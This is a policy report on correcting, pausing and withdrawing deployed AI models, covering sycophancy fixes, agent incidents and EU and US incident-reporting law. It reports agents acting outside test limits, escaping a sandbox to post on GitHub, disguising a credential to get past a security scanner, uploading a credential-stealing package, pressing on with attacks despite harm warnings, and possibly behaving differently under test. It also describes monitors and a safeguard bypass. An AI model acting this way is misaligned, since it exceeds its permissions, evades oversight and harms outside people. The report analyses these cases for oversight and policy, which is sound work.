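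Retraining is meant to change the model's default. One early method fine-tuned the model on questions and answers created so that the truth did not depend on the user's stated opinion. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that this significantly reduced sycophancy on prompts outside the training data. The paper's own method adjusts only parts of the model associated with sycophancy, which should reduce the risk of changing other behaviour. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to five small models to check that its effect did not depend on one of them. It evaluates each model on a set of measures, not all of which are expected to improve, which is sensible because a model can stop one kind of flattery and keep another.

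These studies used different models and tests, so their results do not show which approach works better. OpenAI's figures do not show this either, because they do not cover its April 2025 patch.

Mu and colleagues compared two ways of improving a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, though their comparison concerns obedience to system prompts in general. In the first, they showed the model its own answer in an extra prompt and asked it to edit the answer to follow the system prompt better. In the second, they retrained the model on real system prompts, including pairs of good and bad answers.

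| Test | Original model | Asked to check its answer | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system prompts, handwritten messages | 47.3% | 51.5% | 66.9% |
| Real system prompts, distracting examples | 61.9% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Rules in games and security tasks | 54.9% | 50.5% | 83.2% |
| Protecting an access code | 55.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| Precise format requirements | 66.2% | 70.4% | 83.8% |

Retraining was better on every test, while the extra prompt helped on three and hurt on two, though several of its effects are small enough to be chance. The comparison somewhat favours retraining because some of the training data came from the same collections of system prompts as the first two tests, although the researchers excluded the test prompts themselves. A larger model might also be better at correcting its own answers.

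Any remedy for sycophancy can make a model reject valid challenges as well as mistaken ones. Suppose a model gives way to 60 percent of mistaken challenges and accepts 90 percent of valid ones, and an instruction to stand firm lowers these rates to 30 and 50 percent. If users are wrong in 80 of every 100 challenges, the instruction reduces the model's errors from 50 to 34, but if users are right in 80, it increases them from 20 to 46. A test that includes only mistaken users would show a clear improvement in both cases.

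Retraining has not made current models immune to pressure. On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study in which researchers challenged chatbots that had first answered questions about climate change correctly. After repeated challenges, all fifteen models eventually adopted mistaken views from the user, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). The models did not necessarily abandon every correct answer, and the account doesn't include the number of challenges it took. Counting the challenges would help providers measure how well a patch works. If a model usually gives way after two challenges without the new instruction and after six with it, the patch has helped, but someone with a fixed delusion may challenge the model far more than six times.

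## Pausing and withdrawing agent models in 2026

A chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. When a model works as an agent, the harness carries out its tool calls as they arrive, so the agent may have sent a message or deleted a file before anyone reads the tool calls. Restoring an earlier version changes which model writes the next tool call, but it doesn't retrieve data the agent has sent elsewhere, remove files it has left on other people's computers or recall its messages.

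### What remains after an agent stops

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. In one of its own security tests, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, believing this was part of the simulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The package contained code for collecting login details, and 15 outside computers installed it, according to *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a blog post by the company noze. Switching off Mythos 5 could not remove the package from those computers, and anyone whose login details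 the package had already sent out would still have to change them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but it needed hours and days more to work out what the agents had done. It also had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the affected users, SecurityBrief UK reported.

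In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the attack ended because the maintainer refused the code twice and the run then reached its time limit, not because of the emergency stop.

AISI could trace the agents' actions because it had transcripts of every run. A provider may have no such record when customers run agents on their own computers. Some effects of an agent's work, such as a scheduled program it set up, also continue after the provider pauses or withdraws the model.

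### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had begun using the model internally, with limits and monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. The new model often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, with instructions to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own rules, which were to post results on GitHub, and after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox that let it do so.

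OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted. Nobody was harmed, but the case shows that a provider can do little once an agent has published something useful to others.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and said so in its comments to the user.

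OpenAI says it paused the model because of "incidents like these" but does not single out one incident as the trigger. It gives no date for the first incident or the pause, so we don't know how long the model stayed in use between them. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks.

Long tasks give even a mostly obedient model many chances to break a rule. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 5 percent chance of breaking a rule at least once in a 50-step task and an 86 percent chance in a 2,000-step task. Some agents now run for days. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours in one simulated network attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No user can approve every step of a run that long, and a series of steps that each look acceptable can still lead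 to something the user would have refused.

OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. But the user wants the task finished and may be too quick to dismiss an alarm.

The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, as researchers had found with chatbots in long conversations, so it also trained this one to remember them better. It built new tests from the observed failures and made sessions easier for users to inspect.

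To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the situations perfectly. Because all the situations came from known failures, the test could not measure how well the monitor would detect new kinds of failure.

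Some of the low-severity ratings are debatable. If OpenAI based them on the damage done, they partly reflect luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

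OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in internal use of the model since it restored access, though this does not cover every test the company ran. Also in July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model and said the models involved had reduced safeguards, so the breach is not a fair test of the new monitor.

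### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them, because of a government order, not because the models had started to act on their own against users' wishes. The order imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its first statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the national security concern.

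CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With such a check, it could have kept the models available to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says developers now need to consider whether they should have one.

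| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from both models | US government |
| 12 June | Suspend both models for everyone | Anthropic |
| 26 June | Let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | US government |
| 30 June | Lift the export controls | US Department of Commerce |
| 1 July | Return Fable 5 to users worldwide | Anthropic |

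The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the day after they ended. Anthropic gave no date for its return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. All other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, but customers had to switch to them without the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before an ordinary retirement.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

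Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. But if its tests are right, the suspension did little to stop attackers from getting this particular help, because several models that could provide it were still available.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to the usual fallback, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported no change to Fable 5's weights. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99 percent figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses.

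It is hard to tell from this account how much the classifier contributed to the government's decision to lift the controls. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the government may have wanted a response to the report more than a large technical improvement.

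Anthropic also complained that governments and companies have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one. The current proposal scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
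- how easily someone could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if weaker models can do the same work. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed their severity. That would probably be better than a complete suspension if a new classifier can block the problem and the company can train it quickly enough. In this case the work took up to 18 days.

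### Telling an agent what is off limits

A provider could avoid suspending an agent if a clear instruction were enough to keep it within its limits. AISI tested this with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated everything Astra encountered, so its actions affected no real systems. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

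Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Going back to GPT-5.5 would have removed the behaviour in this test, but some capability would have been lost.

AISI then gave Astra a list of the local systems it was allowed to attack and told it everything else was off limits. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Help Net Security gives no rate for the new wording, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

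Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test does not show what Astra would have done after a plain refusal. But a provider that wants agents to ask first should make sure that a person, or at least a fixed rule, can deny the request.

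The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning that finding no failures in its own tests does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the same kind of behaviour, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so there was no public version to roll back.

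### Correcting an agent during an attack

Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious Mythos 5 run to study a later stage of the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled the safeguards Anthropic uses on general releases. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

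In some replays, the researchers edited the model's own notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. In others, they waited until the attack had begun and then inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Infobae reported the results:

| Stage of the run | Without the added information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% |
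| During the attack | Stopped by itself in 2% | Stopped by itself in 5% |

The early warning prevented most attacks, while the later evidence made almost no difference. The increase from 2 to 5 percent could be chance. With 100 replays of each kind, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points.

Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's progress notes described the plan as already proven, and the model discounted later signs of harm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found much the same in its own investigation. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm but continued anyway, and in its reasoning it frequently treated real targets as simulated. More information would not have helped much, since the model could explain it away.

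These rates come from one transcript, which Anthropic chose because the run had gone badly. They also don't directly measure the effect of a prompt patch, because the researchers changed the model's notes and not its system prompt. The model might give more weight to a new system prompt, but the same notes would still influence it.

Replacing the model before the attack might have worked about as well as the warning. Kumari reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays from the same point. Retraining also seems to have helped. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a newer assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent with real access to other people's systems.

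Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models misbehave less in tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have learned to behave better, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested, in which case the lower rates of misbehavior would not carry over to real work.

Judging by the replays, ending the run is a better response to an attack already under way than sending the agent new instructions. If the task still needs to be done, a new run should start without the old notes. AISI is adding monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen, and is restricting internet access so that containment does not depend on the model's choices.

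## What the law requires after a deployed model misbehaves

OpenAI and xAI decided for themselves when and how to correct GPT-4o and Grok in 2025. The European Union and California now require providers to report some incidents, and EU officials can demand a correction. But the EU's clearest duty to correct a faulty AI system doesn't apply until December 2027 and probably would not have covered either chatbot.

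### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4o, from an AI system built on one, such as ChatGPT. The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives examples that include systems used in biometrics, employment, education and migration. AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates can also be high-risk.

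The European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act includes the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also tell distributors and, where relevant, the businesses using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

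No equivalent article requires the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it on its own initiative. Instead, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also ask for mitigations if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Article 93 sets no deadline, and the Commission's AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

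National authorities have a separate power over AI systems that present a risk, including those not classified as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority that finds such a system in breach of the Act must have it corrected, withdrawn or recalled within at most 15 working days. The authority can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

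| Rule | Whom it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20, duty to correct | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 55, duty to report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 79, correction ordered by an authority | Operators of risky systems that break the Act | 2 August 2026 |
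| Article 93, measures requested by the Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

The dates for Article 20 come from artificialintelligenceact.eu, which annotates the Act. According to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most high-risk systems already in use when the new rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A short prompt patch probably wouldn't end that exemption, but a new model might.

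### Who can order a correction

The AI Office would handle most cases involving ChatGPT or Grok. With some exceptions, Article 75 makes it solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and for systems built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT falls into the first group. Grok's public bot falls into both, since xAI makes the model and X is a designated platform.

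The AI Office has the powers of a national authority and can order a company to comply within a "reasonable period". It can also make a company's own promises binding. If the company disobeys, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, or about €55 million a day, the penalty could reach about €2.7 million a day. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* also lists powers to inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and require a company to keep data.

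People outside government can ask the AI Office to act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a form for complaints about AI systems, an email channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and an anonymous tool for whistleblowers. An API customer that believes a faulty snapshot breaks the rules for models could use the email channel, but the customer must give its name, and the provider it depends on may get access to the file.

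None of these routes is designed for the first hours of an incident, so an early correction still depends on the provider. For example, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

### Withdrawal and recall when nothing leaves the server

For ordinary products, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines recall as getting a product back from the people who have it, and withdrawal as stopping a product that is in the supply chain from reaching the market. These definitions fit physical goods such as toasters better than they fit ChatGPT, whose users have nothing to return.

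The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, defined recall as returning a system to its provider. In the final Act, *Article 3* adds "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. A provider can therefore recall a hosted system by shutting it off. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would fit this definition, although Anthropic acted on a US order.

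The meaning of withdrawal is less clear for a hosted system. It could mean that the provider closes the system to new customers and lets existing ones continue. But the Act defines making a system available as supplying it for distribution or use, so a regulator could argue that a provider supplies a hosted system again with every answer. Withdrawal would then require the provider to switch the system off for everyone. The narrower interpretation seems better, because the broader one leaves almost no difference between withdrawal and recall.

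Two gaps in the wording also leave room for dispute. First, the definition of recall covers systems "made available to deployers", and the Act doesn't count people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Read literally, the definition excludes most people who use a chatbot at home. A provider of a high-risk system could still disable it for them, since Article 20 lists disabling separately. Second, the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models. The natural solution is to give them the same meanings there, but the Act doesn't explicitly do so.

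The difference matters most for the API. If the Commission asked a provider to recall a model, the provider would presumably have to disable every snapshot containing the fault, including those that customers had pinned, as well as remove the model from its own app. Any downloaded copies of the weights would stay in use.

### When a prompt patch counts as corrective action

The AI Act uses the term "corrective action" without defining it. The 2019 regulation on ordinary products defines it as any action a company takes to end a breach of the rules, whether or not an authority required it. If the same meaning applies to AI, any technical method that ends the breach would count, whether it is a prompt patch, a rollback, a router rule or retraining.

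By this interpretation, a patch that halves the number of unlawful answers is useful but doesn't complete the correction. The provider would need measurements to show that the breach had ended. A rollback would qualify only if the earlier version complied with the Act. Under Article 79, the provider must also correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU, so a provider that fixed its chatbot would still have to fix another product with the same fault.

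A quick fix to a high-risk system can require a new assessment under the Act if it is a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Restoring a version that has already passed its assessment should be easier to justify than installing an untested prompt. A provider could further reduce the risk of needing a new assessment by including emergency patches and rollbacks in the original one, because the definition excludes changes planned there.

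Providers of high-risk systems must also preserve evidence. Under *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The rule restricts investigations, so it probably doesn't forbid an urgent rollback to protect users. The safest course is to save the faulty weights, the full prompt and the logs, correct the system and notify the authorities immediately. Engineers can then run ablations on a copy.

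### Incident-reporting deadlines

A provider may have to report an incident even when no authority has ordered it to correct the model. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) explains that Article 55 sets a separate duty to report incidents involving general-purpose models. That article requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing deadlines. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines.

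| Rules | Deadline for the initial report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; the underlying duty has applied since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | No practical effect until the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 |
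| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU deadlines begin when the provider becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement, so a provider that fails to notice a fault for a month can still report on time. Under Article 73, the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out that this makes the short deadlines easier to meet.

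New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both laws deal with extreme events. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

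The deception category fits the problems with agents better than it fits a flattering chatbot. The long-running OpenAI model that disguised a login credential in 2026 evaded a security scanner when it wasn't being tested for that behaviour. But OpenAI probably didn't have to report it, because the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the model had told the user what it was doing. Both states' laws require only a report to the authorities, so reporting doesn't guarantee a correction.

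### Today's rules and the GPT-4o update

The EU duty to report incidents with general-purpose models began more than three months after OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. GPT-4o would also have had until August 2027 to comply, because it was already on the market. To see what today's rules would require, suppose OpenAI released the same update to a newer model with systemic risk.

Flattery alone would not be a serious incident under the Act, which requires an outcome such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The screenshots users posted showed dangerous answers but no confirmed harm. If OpenAI had no other evidence, it probably would not have had to report.

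One confirmed case of serious harm could change that, because the definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". If OpenAI had learned on Sunday 27 April that the update had contributed to someone's hospitalisation, the code's deadline would have been 12 May, or 7 May for a death. If it learned of the harm only from a lawsuit months later, the period would begin then. John Jacquez's time in hospital might qualify if the update contributed to it.

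California's law would almost certainly not have required a report, since nothing suggests harm on the scale it describes. New York's law is unlikely to have required one either.

No EU rule would have set OpenAI a fixed deadline for correcting the model. As a general chatbot, ChatGPT is unlikely to count as high-risk, though a business could use it for a high-risk purpose such as sorting job applications. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks. A regulator could plausibly argue that flattery reaching hundreds of millions of people is such a risk, but that argument is untested. OpenAI finished its rollback within days, well before an authority could have completed an evaluation.

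### Today's rules and Grok's posts

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 were public, so there was less doubt about what the model had done. Identifying a serious incident in the legal sense is harder. Grok gave advice on breaking into a man's home, but nobody appears to have acted on it. The remaining possibility is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Antisemitic abuse affects the rights to dignity and equal treatment, but a regulator would still have to identify an obligation that xAI broke.

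If the posts did qualify, xAI would have had 15 days to report them under the code. It noticed them on 8 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July. If Grok had been a high-risk system and the posts had amounted to a widespread infringement across several EU countries, the deadline would have been 10 July, two days before xAI published its explanation. California's law would probably not have applied, because the posts caused no known deaths or injuries.

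The AI Act might not have given officials grounds to order a correction. It bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires labels on some AI-generated material, but it has no general ban on hateful answers. The Digital Services Act is a more natural basis for action against posts on X, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content.

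### What officials have ordered

On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to some of Grok's posts after the bot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation. xAI had already disabled the bot's replies at about 1:13 that morning, Turkish time. The court order did not require xAI to change Grok's prompt or model.

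Other governments have also left the technical fix to the company. Italy's data protection authority told Replika's maker in 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and the US order of June 2026 restricted who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither order required a rollback or specified the wording of a prompt.

This restraint is sensible because a regulator usually can't tell from outside whether a fault comes from the prompt, the harness or the weights. If officials in July 2025 had ordered xAI to delete the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's published prompt, the old instructions that xAI later blamed would have stayed in place. An order to stop a particular kind of answer, with a deadline and a test of the result, would be more useful.

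The EU's main action against Grok came in January 2026, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok and opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. Keeping the documents protects evidence but does not change the model.

EU legislators have since made it easier to demand a correction in such cases. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the amended AI Act bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, so the AI Office could order xAI to correct Grok if it broke them. A prompt patch would satisfy the order only if it stopped Grok from generating the banned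 material.
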